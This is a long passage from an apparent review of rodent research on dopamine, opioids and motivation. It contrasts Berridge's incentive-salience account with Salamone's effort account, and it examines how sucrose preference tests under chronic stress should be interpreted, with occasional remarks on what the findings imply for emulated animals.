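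The same pattern is clearer with tetrabenazine, a drug that prevents neurons from storing dopamine and related transmitters for release. Doctors prescribe it for Huntington's disease, and researchers use it in rats partly because it can cause fatigue and depression. Randall and colleagues divided their 14 rats into the seven that pressed the lever most after an inactive injection and the seven that pressed it least. At the highest dose, the high pressers dropped from an average of 1,059 presses to 101 and increased their chow intake from 5.3 grams to 8.4. The low pressers dropped from 82 presses to 31 and ate a little over 9 grams of chow with or without the drug.

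Because the experimenters divided the rats by their performance on one day, regression to the mean could look like an effect of the drug. Rats that happened to press a lot that day would press less on most other days, whatever they were injected with. If this explained the results, the low pressers should have pressed more on the other days, but at the higher doses they pressed less. The effect on the high pressers also grew steadily with the dose, which regression alone would not explain.

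Tetrabenazine also lowers serotonin and norepinephrine, though less than dopamine. The evidence that the loss of dopamine is what reduces lever pressing comes from attempts to reverse the drug's effects. Salamone and colleagues report that several drugs which increase dopamine signaling, including the antidepressant bupropion, restored the rats' willingness to press. Fluoxetine and citalopram, which act on serotonin, did not, and neither did desipramine, which acts on norepinephrine.

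Tetrabenazine also links these tasks to the taste reactivity test. Pardo and colleagues let rats choose between pressing a lever seven times for a strong sugar solution and drinking a weaker one without pressing. After tetrabenazine, the rats pressed less and drank more of the weak solution. Salamone and Correa (2023) report in *The Neurobiology of Activational Aspects of Motivation* that a dose that reliably reduces pressing for food did not change the rats' preference for the stronger sugar or their hedonic reactions to it. The rats worked less for sugar but liked it as much as before, and unlike Berridge and Robinson's starving rats, they still fed themselves.

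The effect of tetrabenazine may not extend to every species or procedure. *Pharmacological characterisation of the effort for reward task as a measure* reports that haloperidol reduced high-effort responses in male mice without suppressing their chow intake, but tetrabenazine had no effect on how hard they worked. Salamone and Correa list several mouse studies in which tetrabenazine did affect effort, using tasks that involved panel pressing, barrier climbing or wheel running.

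### Other reasons to stop pressing

Drugs and lesions that reduce dopamine can also slow an animal down. The best evidence that slowness does not explain the switch to chow comes from rats with a dopamine-destroying toxin in the accumbens. *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine and the Rate of Operant Lever Pressing* (1998), a review from Salamone's laboratory, describes an experiment in which chow was present only on alternate days. The lesioned rats pressed almost as much as normal rats on days without chow, so they were evidently able to press, but when chow was present they pressed much less and ate more of it.

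Salamone's group found the same thing in a T-shaped maze. One arm held four pellets behind a barrier 44 centimeters high, and the other held two pellets with no barrier. Normal rats usually climbed for the four pellets, while rats with depleted accumbens dopamine chose the two. When the experimenters left the second arm empty, the depleted rats climbed the barrier. In mice, haloperidol did not change which arm they chose when both arms had barriers.

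At higher doses, impaired movement does complicate the results. *Refining the study of decision-making in animals* used a touchscreen on which mice had to reach higher for the better reward. Every dose of haloperidol made the mice choose the high-effort option less often. Only the largest dose also made them miss more trials, and it affected their general movement. The smaller doses are therefore better evidence that the drug affects choice separately from movement.

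A rat that presses slowly also waits longer for each pellet, and it might give up because it dislikes the wait rather than the work. To check this, experimenters used schedules on which a pellet became available after an interval averaging between 30 seconds and two minutes, and a single press then collected it. Salamone and Correa report that accumbens dopamine depletion had little effect on rats' performance on these schedules. When the experimenters also required five or ten presses, depleted rats pressed much less than normal rats, so the extra presses evidently mattered more than the wait.

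Reduced hunger would also make a rat press less, but it should do so whether a pellet requires few presses or many. Aberman and Salamone compared four schedules, which required 1, 4, 16 or 64 presses per pellet. Depleting accumbens dopamine had no significant effect when a pellet required one press, and an increasingly large effect as the requirement rose. Letting rats eat freely for a day beforehand cut pressing by roughly 50 to 60% on all four schedules. Dopamine depletion therefore doesn't affect pressing in the same way as reduced hunger.

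A rat on a progressive schedule gets fuller as the session goes on, and this could well also be part of why a normal rat stops pressing. Fullness is a poor explanation of why a drugged rat stops sooner, because that rat has earned fewer pellets, although any chow it has eaten counts too. Smaller rewards reduce the problem.

The rats in the 2014 study had at least 14 weeks of practice on the schedule before their first drug test, so they may have been pressing out of habit, whatever the food was worth to them. That would make lever presses a poor measure of wanting. But Randall and colleagues' rats pressed less after eating their fill, so their pressing still depended on how much they wanted the food. A stricter test would withhold the pellets, because these rats continued to earn them and could have discovered during the session that they no longer cared for them.

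Finally, low dopamine might interfere with learning or memory. A rat might forget which arm of the maze held more food, or food might stop reinforcing the responses that produce it. Salamone and colleagues found that treated rats still went to the arm with four pellets when neither arm had a barrier, so they remembered it and preferred the larger meal. Rats with depleted accumbens dopamine also kept pressing a lever when each press earned a pellet. They were slow for the first few minutes but made about as many presses overall as untreated rats. If food had stopped reinforcing their behavior, they should have stopped pressing even when a pellet took only one press.

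### Holding the reward constant

All these tasks give the animal a choice between more work for better food and less work for worse food. A drug that changes the choice may have changed how the animal weighs the work or how it values the food. Bailey, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociating the Effects of Dopamine D2 Receptors on Effort-Based vs Value-based Decision*, designed a pair of tasks for mice to separate these two effects.

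In the effort task, a mouse could earn a drop of evaporated milk either by pressing one lever a set number of times or by holding another down. The milk was the same either way, so in the simple model its value cancels out and the choice depends only on the burdens of pressing and holding. The experimenters varied the number of presses from 1 to 160 over successive days and found the number at which each mouse chose pressing and holding equally often. When they lengthened the hold from 5 seconds to 10, the mice were willing to make more presses to avoid it. A mouse could earn at most 50 drops in a session, about half a milliliter of milk, so fullness was unlikely to affect the results much.

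With the hold fixed at 10 seconds, haloperidol made the 16 mice choose more often to hold rather than press. For 13 of them, the experimenters could calculate the number of presses at which the mouse preferred both options equally. On average, this number was lower at both doses than without the drug. A general loss of interest in milk would not produce this shift.

However, the drug also made the mice slower to start on either lever and, at the lower dose, slower to complete a run of presses. (At the higher dose, several mice never completed the longest runs.) It did not make them slower to complete a hold, and if anything they were faster. Pressing had therefore become slower and perhaps also more unpleasant. Time alone had not explained the mice's choices without the drug, because pressing and holding took different amounts of time when the mice preferred them equally. But a larger delay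 might still affect their choices even if a small one did not.

In the value task, five presses on one lever always earned a sugar solution, and between 10 and 80 presses on the other earned a sugar pellet. When the experimenters weakened the solution, the mice were willing to press more for the pellet, so the task detects changes in the rewards' relative value. Bailey and colleagues concluded that haloperidol affected choices based on effort but not those based on value. Filla, Bailey and colleagues (2018) had reached a similar conclusion from mice with extra dopamine receptors in *Striatal dopamine D2 receptors regulate effort but not value-based decision making*.

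The result of the value task is harder to interpret than it looks, because a mouse that chooses the pellet also has to press more. If haloperidol made each press more effortful, and mice subtract effort from value as in the simple model, they should have switched to the sugar solution sooner. But they may instead compare the value they get per press from each reward. In that case, more effortful pressing would affect both options equally and leave the choice unchanged, and so would a proportional drop in wanting for both rewards. The value task therefore provides good evidence that haloperidol did not change the worth of pellets relative to sugar solution, but much weaker evidence that the mice wanted both as much as ever.

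### Incentive salience or willingness to work

Berridge and Salamone agree that animals with reduced dopamine can still like their food, but they disagree about what these animals have lost. Berridge thinks they have lost incentive salience, the pull of the reward and its cues. Salamone distinguishes the direction of motivation, which is what an animal seeks, from its activation, which is how vigorously and persistently the animal seeks it. He thinks low dopamine mainly impairs activation. Such a rat still seeks food and prefers pellets to chow, but it is less willing to work for the pellets.

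In the simple model, Berridge's account is mainly about V and Salamone's is mainly about c. Salamone and Correa use the language of economics, treating the work as a price and arguing that low dopamine makes animals more sensitive to it. They write that the rats' switch to easier food "is not about the food." They leave open whether the work seems harder to the animal or the animal senses that it has less energy.

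The animals' behavior fits this account well. Ren and colleagues found that tetrabenazine slightly slowed rats' pressing within each run but greatly increased the number of long pauses, during which the rats ate chow. The total time the rats spent pressing and eating did not change. Treated rodents also give up wheel running, which they normally find highly rewarding, to drink sugar solution, so the shift does not depend on both options providing food.

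Most of the results, however, would be the same if the rats simply wanted all food less. Suppose that each pellet in the maze is worth 1 and that the effort of climbing the barrier subtracts 1.5. Four pellets behind the barrier are then worth 2.5, more than the two free ones. If the effort subtracts twice as much, the four pellets are worth only 1, and the rat should choose the two free ones. If each pellet loses half its value instead, the four behind the barrier are worth 0.5 and the two free ones are worth 1, so the rat should make the same choice. In both cases it should still climb when the other arm is empty, and still choose four pellets over two when there is no barrier. The maze controls show that the rats can climb and that they remember where the food is, but not whether they are more put off by effort or want food less.

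The same problem affects the experiment with four press requirements. Halving V would leave a pellet well worth one press but perhaps not worth 64, which is the pattern that dopamine depletion produced. Free feeding produced a different pattern, but besides reducing how much a rat wants food, it reduces the rat's need for food and its positive reactions to sugar. The comparison shows that dopamine depletion differs from satiety, but it doesn't rule out that depletion moderately reduces wanting in a rat that is still hungry. Such a rat might well eat free chow, since getting it takes almost no effort.

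The mice that chose between pressing and holding a lever provide the strongest evidence for Salamone's side, because both kinds of work earned the same milk. A defender of incentive salience could reply that a long run of presses requires the mouse to return to the lever repeatedly, and that each return needs some wanting, while a hold needs it only once. Berridge and Robinson gave a similar explanation for why rat pups stopped lapping sucrose. The slower starts and slower runs of presses under haloperidol are consistent with this reply, but also with the idea that dopamine helps animals initiate actions, whatever the reward.

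Berridge and Robinson's laboratory and Salamone's were to some extent studying different dopamine losses. The rats that starved in Berridge and Robinson's experiments had lost dopamine in both the neostriatum and the accumbens. Salamone's group usually depletes the accumbens alone, which shifts rats toward easier food without reducing how much they eat. The starvation therefore does not clearly favor Berridge and Robinson's side, even though eating food that is within reach takes hardly any work.

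The disagreement is also narrower than the labels imply. Salamone and Correa accept that dopamine is critically involved in incentive motivation, and Berridge's concept of wanting has always included working for a reward. Dopamine may well affect both V and c. Which of the two changes could still make a considerable difference to an individual animal. A rat may stop pressing because it has become indifferent to the pellets, or because it finds the work harder, in which case it may want them as much as it ever did.

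## Mice with excess dopamine and rats given opioids

Removing dopamine can make an animal slow or weak as well as unmotivated. Adding dopamine avoids much of this problem, because weakness is unlikely to explain why an animal works harder for food. It also provides another test of Wise's anhedonia hypothesis. If dopamine makes rewards pleasant, animals with extra dopamine should show more liking reactions as well as more effort.

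### Mice that clear dopamine slowly

After a neuron releases dopamine, a protein called the dopamine transporter carries much of it back into the cell. Mice without this transporter have a large excess of dopamine but are also dwarfs, which makes their eating hard to compare with that of normal mice. Researchers at the University of Chicago therefore bred a milder mutant by inserting extra DNA into the transporter's gene. These "knockdown" mice make about 10% of the usual amount of transporter and have 70% more dopamine outside their cells than normal mice, but they eat and grow.

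Susana Peciña and her colleagues compared 12 of these mutants with 12 normal mice in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003). Over four weeks, the mutants ate 21% more chow and drank about 15% more water. The mice lived in pairs, and the experimenters measured intake per pair, so these figures come from about six pairs in each group.

The mice then learned to run down an alley for a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. At first the experimenters withheld food for 22 hours beforehand, but three mutants died within days. They gave the survivors ten days to recover and then withheld food for only 8 hours at a time. Over several sessions, they moved the starting point from 15 to 75 centimeters away from the cereal.

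The mutants reached their best times by the tenth session, when the normal mice were only halfway to theirs. During training, the mutants paused 1.3 times per trial on average and turned back 2.5 times, while the normal mice paused 15.2 times and turned back 12.5 times. With the pauses and detours left out, both groups ran at about the same speed, so the mutants were not simply better runners. Restlessness is also a poor explanation, because the mutants explored more than normal mice in a test chamber but went more directly to the food in the alley.

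For the taste test, each mouse drank from a dish of sucrose solution, and the experimenters scored its mouth and paw movements in the five seconds after each bout of drinking. They used three concentrations (0.01, 0.1 and 1.0 molar). They avoided implanting tubes in the mice's mouths because they feared that the mutants would cope badly with surgery.

Both groups showed more hedonic reactions to the strongest solution than to the weakest, so the test could detect a difference in liking. The mutants did not show more of these reactions than normal mice at any strength, and they showed fewer to the strongest solution. That reduction may be due to chance, because the analysis appears to have counted several bouts from the same mouse as separate observations, which makes small differences look more reliable than they are. The mutants also moved around more, which might have left less time for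 licking their paws. But neither problem would easily hide a large increase in liking.

The standard test has the advantage that the animal does not have to seek anything, and letting the mice drink freely loses this. However, any effect of the mutants' greater wanting should have raised their scores, and the scores did not rise.

### Faster learning or stronger motivation

Later experiments with the same strain made it less likely that the mutants reached the cereal sooner because they learned the task faster. Eight mutants and eight normal mice learned that a light signaled a food pellet, and the median mutant needed 84 pairings and the median normal mouse 82. Nine mutants and nine normal mice also learned at similar rates to press a lever for food.

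The same 18 mice then worked on a progressive-ratio schedule, in which each chocolate-flavored pellet required seven more presses than the last. The experimenters tested them when food restriction had reduced their weight by 15%, then by 8%, and finally with no restriction. The mutants had higher break points than the normal mice when they were hungry, but not when they could eat freely. They pressed an inactive second lever no more than the normal mice did, so they were not pressing levers indiscriminately.

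In an effort-choice task, eight mutants and nine normal mice could press 30 times for a chocolate pellet or eat free chow. The mutants pressed more and got a larger share of their food by working. They also tended to eat less chow, though not to a statistically reliable degree. The gap in pressing was larger when chow was available than when it was not. A general increase in appetite should have made the mutants eat more chow too, so they seem more willing to work for the pellets in particular.

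These mice had extra dopamine all their lives, so their brains may have developed differently. *Dopamine scales performance in the absence of new learning* (2006) describes a strain in which experimenters could reduce the transporter in adulthood. They trained the mice first, then raised their dopamine and tested them again. The mice performed better on a task they already knew, which neither faster learning nor abnormal development can readily explain.

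None of this shows whether the mutants wanted the food more or minded the work less. *Putting desire on a budget*, a review of dopamine's role in how animals use energy, cites Salamone's evidence that dopamine changes how hard animals work for a preferred food, but not which food they prefer when both are free. The review also argues that extra dopamine doesn't make food more pleasant or change what animals choose, although the mutants in the effort-choice task did get a larger share of their food by working.

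### A cue that makes rats press harder

An experiment with amphetamine, which raises dopamine, gives better evidence that dopamine affects wanting itself. Wyvell and Berridge (2000), in *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. In separate sessions, with the levers locked, a light came on for 30 seconds and three free pellets followed. The rats learned what the lever did and what the light meant, but during training they never pressed the lever while the light was on.

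In the final test, the experimenters injected amphetamine or salt water into the outer shell of the accumbens and let the rats press the lever, which no longer produced sucrose. The light came on every few minutes, whatever the rats were doing. Psychologists call this procedure Pavlovian-instrumental transfer. Because the rats ate no sucrose during the test, the drug could not have made them press more by making sucrose taste better. The light could not have acted as a reward for pressing either, because pressing did not turn it on.

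The light made the rats press more even without the drug, and amphetamine increased its effect. The experimenters analyzed the square root of the number of presses, and on that scale the light's effect rose from 0.77 after salt water to 1.35, 1.84 and 2.10 after the three doses of amphetamine. The drug had no such effect in rats for which the light had not predicted sucrose. Each group had eight rats.

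Another eight rats heard sounds from the wall instead of seeing a light on the lever. Amphetamine more than doubled their pressing during a sound that predicted sucrose, but did not change it in silence or during a sound that predicted nothing. The rats were therefore not pressing more just because a bright lever attracted them.

Amphetamine increased pressing mainly while the cue was on, as Berridge's account predicts. If the drug only made work seem easier, it should have increased pressing with or without the cue. Dopamine may also affect how hard work seems, since this task required too little effort to rule that out.

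To find out whether the drug also increased liking, Wyvell and Berridge infused a mixture of sucrose and quinine into the mouths of 11 other rats. They chose a bittersweet taste to detect changes in both hedonic and aversive reactions. None of the three doses increased hedonic reactions. If anything, these reactions decreased, but the decrease was statistically significant only when they left out the middle dose. Morphine injected at a similar site had increased hedonic reactions in an earlier study, so the test could show an increase.

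Repeated exposure to addictive drugs can have a similar effect that lasts much longer, according to Berridge and colleagues. Robinson and Berridge write that they too once believed dopamine causes pleasure. They point out that if it did, people whose dopamine systems had become more sensitive should enjoy their drugs more and be able to take less, which is not what happens in addiction.

### What licking suggests about dopamine

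The results differ when researchers measure liking by how rats lick. A rat drinking from a spout licks in bursts, and researchers often treat longer bursts as a sign that the drink tastes better. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy*, a review of this research, reports that drugs which block one family of dopamine receptors shorten the bursts. One of these drugs, raclopride, had much the same effect as diluting the sucrose. The usual interpretation would be that raclopride made the sucrose less pleasant.

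Castro and colleagues reply that a rat has to approach a spout and choose to keep drinking, so the pattern of licking depends partly on wanting. That is a good reason to give more weight to reactions to infused tastes, but it does not prove that the licking result is unrelated to pleasure. Both measures give higher scores for stronger sugar but conflicting results for dopamine, so at least one must reflect something besides liking.

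Mice with too much dopamine show why burst length can be a misleading measure of liking. *Elevated dopamine alters consummatory pattern generation and increases behavioral variability during learning* (Rossi and Yin, 2015) reports that mice with no dopamine transporter licked more because their bouts lasted longer. The mice may have liked the drink more, but each lick also lasted longer and the gaps between licks were shorter, so the mutation had changed the licking movement itself.

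### Opioid sites that increase liking

Injections of opioids do increase liking, but only in certain parts of the brain. Berridge and his collaborators found these places by injecting tiny amounts of DAMGO, a drug that activates mu opioid receptors, at different sites in different rats. They call a site where the drug increases liking reactions a hedonic hotspot.

One hotspot lies toward the front and top of the accumbens shell and makes up less than a tenth of the accumbens. Berridge and colleagues report that DAMGO doubles or triples the number of hedonic reactions to sucrose there. Anandamide, which the brain makes and which acts on the same receptors as cannabis, more than doubles these reactions in an overlapping area. Another hotspot occupies the back half of the ventral pallidum, a region that receives much of the accumbens's output. Smith and Berridge mapped this hotspot and found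 that it measures about 0.8 cubic millimeters, according to Castro and colleagues.

Neurons in the pallidal hotspot also respond to how good a taste is. Berridge and colleagues recorded them while rats tasted sucrose or salt water three times as concentrated as seawater. The neurons normally fired more to the sucrose. When the rats were short of sodium, they reacted as positively to the salt water as to the sucrose, and the neurons fired as vigorously to both.

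The injections that increase liking also make rats eat more, as this summary shows:

| Injection | Hedonic reactions to sucrose | Eating |
|---|---|---|
| DAMGO in the accumbens hotspot | Rose | Rose |
| DAMGO in most of the rest of the accumbens | No increase | Rose |
| DAMGO toward the back of the accumbens shell | Fell | Rose |
| DAMGO in the posterior ventral pallidum | Rose | Rose |
| DAMGO in the front half of the ventral pallidum | Fell | Fell |
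| Bicuculline anywhere in the ventral pallidum | No change | Rose |

Bicuculline blocks receptors for GABA, a neurotransmitter that usually inhibits neurons. It shows that eating can rise without liking even inside the pallidal hotspot.

Animals may eat more because they enjoy food more, so the amount they eat doesn't measure wanting alone. Peciña and Berridge (2013), in *Dopamine or opioid stimulation of nucleus accumbens similarly amplify cue-triggered ‘wanting’*, therefore used the transfer test, in which rats get no sucrose to enjoy. They tested 38 rats with injection sites in the accumbens core or the inner part of its shell. Each rat received DAMGO, amphetamine and salt water on different days.

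Both drugs roughly doubled the extra pressing that a sucrose cue produced. The increase began within seconds of the cue starting, lasted until the 30-second cue ended and faded over about the next 30 seconds. Neither drug changed pressing at other times. They worked about equally well at nearly every site, inside and outside the hotspot, except that DAMGO had no reliable effect at the front edge of the accumbens.

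Opioids increase wanting almost everywhere in the accumbens, and in the hotspot they also increase liking. Dopamine increases only wanting, even in the hotspot. Peciña and Berridge therefore reject the simple view that opioids control liking and dopamine controls wanting. The comparison used one dose of each drug, so the results might differ at other doses.

### Whether liking can rise alone

Extra dopamine increases wanting without increasing liking, whereas DAMGO in a hotspot increases both. These treatments alone therefore show only half of a double dissociation, because neither increases liking without increasing wanting.

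A drug that increases pressing but not taste reactions could still be acting on a single quantity, if extra taste reactions require a larger rise in that quantity than extra pressing does. Amphetamine might raise it a little, enough to increase only pressing, while DAMGO in the hotspot raises it a lot. DAMGO in the hotspot should then have increased pressing more than amphetamine did, but the two drugs increased it about equally. This evidence against a single quantity is not decisive, because the rats might already have been pressing as much as they could.

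Injecting DAMGO toward the back of the accumbens shell makes rats eat more but reduces their liking reactions to sucrose. This result is harder to explain with a single quantity, which would have to rise and fall at the same time. These rats are the closest case so far to consummatory anhedonia without a loss of motivation. They suggest that an emulated rat that worked and ate normally might still have lost some of its liking for food.

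Liking has also risen without wanting, but only after experimenters had interfered with wanting. In the clearest case, the sodium-deficient rats with amygdala damage reacted more positively to strong salt water but did not drink it. This supports the view that liking and wanting are separate processes, although the experiment used salt instead of sugar and measured drinking instead of effort.

The experiment that combined an opioid in the accumbens with an opioid blocker in the pallidum supports the same conclusion, since the blocker mainly disrupted the opioid's increase in liking. Berridge and colleagues infer that both hotspots must take part to increase liking, but not to increase wanting. If they are right, this would explain why wanting often rises without liking, while the reverse is rare.

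Other treatments might raise liking alone in an undamaged brain. Castro and colleagues report that drugs acting on two other opioid receptors, delta and kappa, increase liking reactions in the accumbens hotspot, and that orexin, a chemical the hypothalamus makes, increases them in the pallidal hotspot. Any of these treatments would complete the double dissociation if it left eating and work unchanged.

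The evidence supports the view that liking and wanting are two processes that can change separately, but it is much stronger for wanting without liking than for liking without wanting. Berridge and his collaborators produced nearly all the taste-reaction results, so confirmation from laboratories with no stake in the theory would be very useful.

### Why the two usually change together

Hunger, a common influence outside the laboratory, increases both liking and wanting. Hungry rats show more hedonic reactions to sugar, and in the progressive-ratio experiment the normal mice's break points rose with each increase in food restriction. Orexin may contribute, since it is involved in hunger and also increases liking in the ventral pallidum.

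This makes sense because a rat that has to find its own food would gain little from enjoying it more when hungry if it did not seek it. A rat that stops pressing because it is full probably likes the sugar less as well, but one that stops because its dopamine is low may like it as much as before. The same drop in pressing would therefore support different conclusions about an emulated rat, depending on what had gone wrong in the simulation.

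## Stressed mice and the sucrose preference test

Drugs, lesions and mutations let experimenters choose which part of the brain's chemistry to change. Chronic stress is much less selective, but it is a major risk factor for depression in people, so researchers often use it to produce something like depression in rats and mice. Gencturk and Unal distinguish an animal model, a treatment meant to bring about a state resembling a human disorder, from a behavioral test, which measures the outcome. Here stress is the model, and the usual test for anhedonia is the sucrose preference test. Stressed mice tend to show a weaker preference for sucrose, and many researchers conclude that sugar no longer gives them pleasure. Two studies from 2023 recorded every lick during the test and reached different conclusions about what the mice had lost.

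### Two bottles and a single score

The animal can drink from a bottle of water or a bottle of weak sugar solution, usually 1 or 2% sucrose. Its score is the share of its intake that comes from the sugar bottle. Unstressed mice score around 90%, and chronically stressed mice often score much lower. Wulff, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *How Sucrose Preference Is Gained and Lost*, note that selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, a common class of antidepressants, restore the preference after about two weeks of treatment but not after a day or two. People with depression also respond to these drugs only after a delay.

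A lower score suggests a loss of liking, since both bottles take equally little work to drink from, but the score also depends on the mouse walking to a bottle and knowing which one holds the sugar. Experimenters examine these steps separately with a lickometer, which registers an electrical signal each time the animal licks.

Rodents lick in bouts separated by pauses. A mouse can therefore prefer sugar in two ways, by starting more bouts at the sugar bottle or by making more licks in each bout there. Let f be the fraction of all bouts that take place at the sugar bottle, and let r be the average number of licks in a sugar bout divided by the average number in a water bout. The preference, counted in licks, is then:

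preference = f × r / (f × r + 1 − f)

The usual sucrose preference score cannot distinguish a mouse that has changed where it goes from one that has changed how it responds to the taste. Suppose three quarters of a mouse's drinking bouts are at the sugar bottle, and those bouts are three times as long as its water bouts. Its preference is 90%. If it starts visiting the two bottles equally often but still drinks three times as long at the sugar, its preference falls to 75%. It also falls to 75% if the mouse keeps visiting the sugar bottle as often as before but its sugar bouts shorten to the length of its water bouts.

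Researchers treat the number of licking bouts as a measure of seeking and their length as a measure of palatability. Wright, Gilmour and Dwyer (2020), in *Wistar Kyoto Rats Display Anhedonia In Consumption*, summarize the evidence that bout length reflects palatability. Bouts get longer as a sugar solution gets stronger, and shorter when it contains more bitter quinine. The total amount a rat drinks rises with sugar concentration at first, but falls at high concentrations as the rat fills up.

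Wulff and colleagues found further support in 20 unstressed male mice. Before the mice had any sugar, they were given two bottles of water and drank mostly from one. They started more bouts at the favored bottle, but those bouts were not reliably longer. When one bottle held sugar, they started more bouts at it and also licked longer in each. Bout length therefore increased with a preference for a taste, but not reliably with a preference for a place.

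Bout length is still a less direct measure of liking than reactions to an infused taste, because wanting and changes in the licking movement can also affect it.

### Fewer visits to the sugar bottle

Wulff and colleagues tested mice overnight in their home cages, with ordinary chow available. They defined a bout as four or more licks less than a second apart. The mice had one night to get used to the sugar, then two test nights, and the experimenters swapped the bottles' positions between nights.

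They also estimated whether the mice remembered where the sugar was. After a break of more than five minutes, unstressed mice returned to the sugar bottle more often than to the water. This difference was absent in the first two hours of the night but clear in the last two, which is consistent with the mice learning the location. Mice that started at the wrong bottle sometimes corrected themselves, and switches within a minute were more often from water to sugar than from sugar to water.

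The experimenters then stressed 16 male and seven female mice for two to three weeks. For four hours a day, they confined each mouse in a tilted tube and exposed it to loud noise, flashing lights and the smell of fox urine. The next preference test began 29 hours after the last session. The experimenters called the eight males whose sucrose preference was now below 70% "susceptible" and the eight that stayed above 70% "resilient." Only one female fell below 70%, so the detailed comparison covers males.

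Before the stress, the susceptible males had started many more bouts at the sugar bottle than at the water. Afterward, they started about as many at each. Their bouts got longer at both bottles, and were still longer at the sugar bottle than at the water. Wulff and colleagues concluded that chronic stress had reduced reward seeking but not the palatability of sugar.

Sorting the mice by their preference after stress guaranteed that the susceptible group would look worse on some measure of drinking. It did not determine whether the number of bouts or their length would change, so the contrast between the two is still informative. The longer bouts can't mean that the mice liked sugar more, because water bouts lengthened too. The mice also drank more in total after the stress, so they may have been thirstier. Greater thirst could have lengthened every bout and hidden a modest loss of liking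 for sugar, though it would not explain why sugar bouts remained longer than water bouts.

The volumes the mice drank also fit poorly with the idea that they had stopped enjoying sugar. Susceptible males still drank more sugar solution than water after the stress. The reliable change in volume was that they drank more water, which lowers the preference score even if sugar intake stays the same.

Memory may explain part of the result. After the stress, the susceptible males no longer returned to the sugar bottle more often than to the water, either because they had forgotten where it was or because they no longer cared. The resilient males are a better guide to how stress affects memory. They also returned to the sugar less reliably after the stress, but when they started at the water they often switched quickly to the sugar. They seem to have forgotten where the sugar was but still wanted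 it. The susceptible males did not make these quick switches, but they had not made them before the stress either, so this does not show that they had stopped wanting sugar.

Presumably, an emulated mouse could lose its preference for sugar because of a fault in its simulated memory, while still liking and wanting sugar as much as before.

### A parameter called hedonia

The second study, *A computational analysis of mouse behavior in the sucrose preference test* (Verharen, de Jong and colleagues, 2023), used a mathematical model to separate learning from the value of the sugar. The researchers put mice in a test chamber for 12 hours with water and 1% sucrose but no food. They treated each bout of drinking as a choice between the bottles, and counted a new bout after any pause of at least five seconds.

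In the model, a mouse starts out assigning a value of zero to both bottles and revises these values as it drinks. Each bout updates the value of the chosen bottle:

new value = old value + α × tanh(licks/10) × (true value − old value)

The learning rate α determines how much the mouse learns from each bout. The term tanh(licks/10) rises from 0 toward 1 as the bout gets longer, so the mouse learns more from longer bouts. The true value of water is fixed at 1, and the true value of sugar is ρ, which Verharen and colleagues call the hedonia parameter. If ρ is 2 and α is 0.1, a first bout of ten licks raises the value of the sugar bottle from 0 to about 0.15, and a second bout of ten licks raises it to about 0.29.

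The mouse then chooses between the bottles according to the difference in their learned values:

probability of choosing sugar = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of sugar bottle − value of water bottle))

A mouse that has fully learned both values chooses sugar 73% of the time if ρ is 2, and 88% of the time if ρ is 3. These figures leave out a third parameter, for how a bottle's value drifts while the mouse neglects it, which had little effect on the results. A mouse that drinks very little doesn't learn much, so its choices can stay close to random however good the sugar is.

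Verharen and colleagues used the model to interpret the effects of four weeks of mild stress, which included wet bedding, tilted cages, crowding, cold and flashing lights. Stressed mice of both sexes had a lower sucrose preference and made fewer licks in total. The difference in preference appeared only in the second half of the 12-hour test, so it would not have shown up in a shorter test.

In males, the fraction of bouts at the sugar bottle and the ratio of sugar bout length to water bout length both fell. The fitted ρ fell too, and Verharen and colleagues concluded that the males had become anhedonic. In females, only the fraction of sugar bouts fell. None of the model's parameters changed reliably, so the researchers attributed the females' lower preference to the fact that they drank less and so had less opportunity to learn which bottle was better.

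The model is useful because it shows how mice with the same preference score can differ, but "hedonia" is a misleading name for ρ. Verharen and colleagues fitted ρ to the order in which the mice chose the bottles, and in the model bout length affected only how much the mice learned. If a stressed mouse liked sugar as much as before but wanted it less, it would choose more evenly between the bottles, and the fitted ρ would fall just as it would if the mouse had stopped enjoying sugar.

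The study's checks show that ρ is a relative value. It rose when the experimenters made the water bitter with quinine, although the sugar was the same, and fell when they put chow in the chamber. Less hungry mice may have liked the sugar less, wanted it less or both.

The model also could not distinguish a mouse that valued sugar less from one that chose more randomly. The researchers therefore used the same randomness setting for every mouse, so any extra randomness would appear as lower hedonia. They argue that more random choice could also count as a form of anhedonia. That may be reasonable if anhedonia covers every problem with reward, but a mouse that chooses more randomly does not necessarily like sugar any less.

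The fall in the bout-length ratio, which the experimenters measured directly, is better evidence that stressed males liked sugar less. But the ratio can also fall because water bouts get longer, so Verharen and colleagues recommend using it as a sign of hedonia only when the change comes from sugar bouts alone. In another of their experiments, four hours of restraint lowered the ratio in females mainly by changing how they drank water, and the researchers did not count this as anhedonia. The ratio and ρ are also not interchangeable, since the ratio accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in ρ across their unstressed mice.

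### How the length of the test changes its meaning

Verharen and colleagues also ran simulations to measure how much of the variation in choices between mice came from ρ and how much from learning. ρ explained only 8.3% of the variation in the share of choices that went to sugar in a two-hour test, compared with 38.7% in a 12-hour test. Differences in learning rate mattered more until the mice had made about 180 choices.

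Swapping the bottles made the problem worse, because the mice had to relearn the locations. When the simulation swapped them every 75 choices, ρ never explained more than 9.9% of the variation. Verharen and colleagues therefore recommend long tests without swaps. But the mice in the other study favored one side even when both bottles held water, and swapping the bottles is the simplest way to keep such a habit from being mistaken for a preference for sugar.

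These percentages describe differences among unstressed mice, because the simulations used the variation in that group. They do not measure what share of any effect of stress comes from hedonia. If stress greatly lowered ρ but did not affect learning, ρ would explain the difference between stressed and unstressed groups even in a test where it explained little of the variation within each group.

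An experiment shows that poor learning can lower the score in real mice. The experimenters gave five mice a protein that let light silence neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and tested them in three 20-minute stages. Silencing the neurons in the first stage reduced the preference for sugar, but silencing them in the second, after the mice had learned which bottle was which, did not. If silencing had made sugar less attractive, it should have lowered the preference in both stages. An experimenter who had silenced the neurons only in the first stage might have reported anhedonia.

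### Why the two studies disagree

The main differences between the two experiments on chronic stress are these:

| | Wulff and colleagues | Verharen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | Restraint with noise, lights, tilting and fox odor, 2–3 weeks | Varied mild stressors, 4 weeks |
| Food during the test | Chow | None |
| Test | Two nights, after practice with sugar | One 12-hour session |
| Bottles swapped | Yes, between nights | No |
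| End of a bout | Pause of 1 second | Pause of 5 seconds |
| Total drinking after stress | Rose | Fell |
| Share of bouts at sugar, males | Fell in the susceptible half | Fell |
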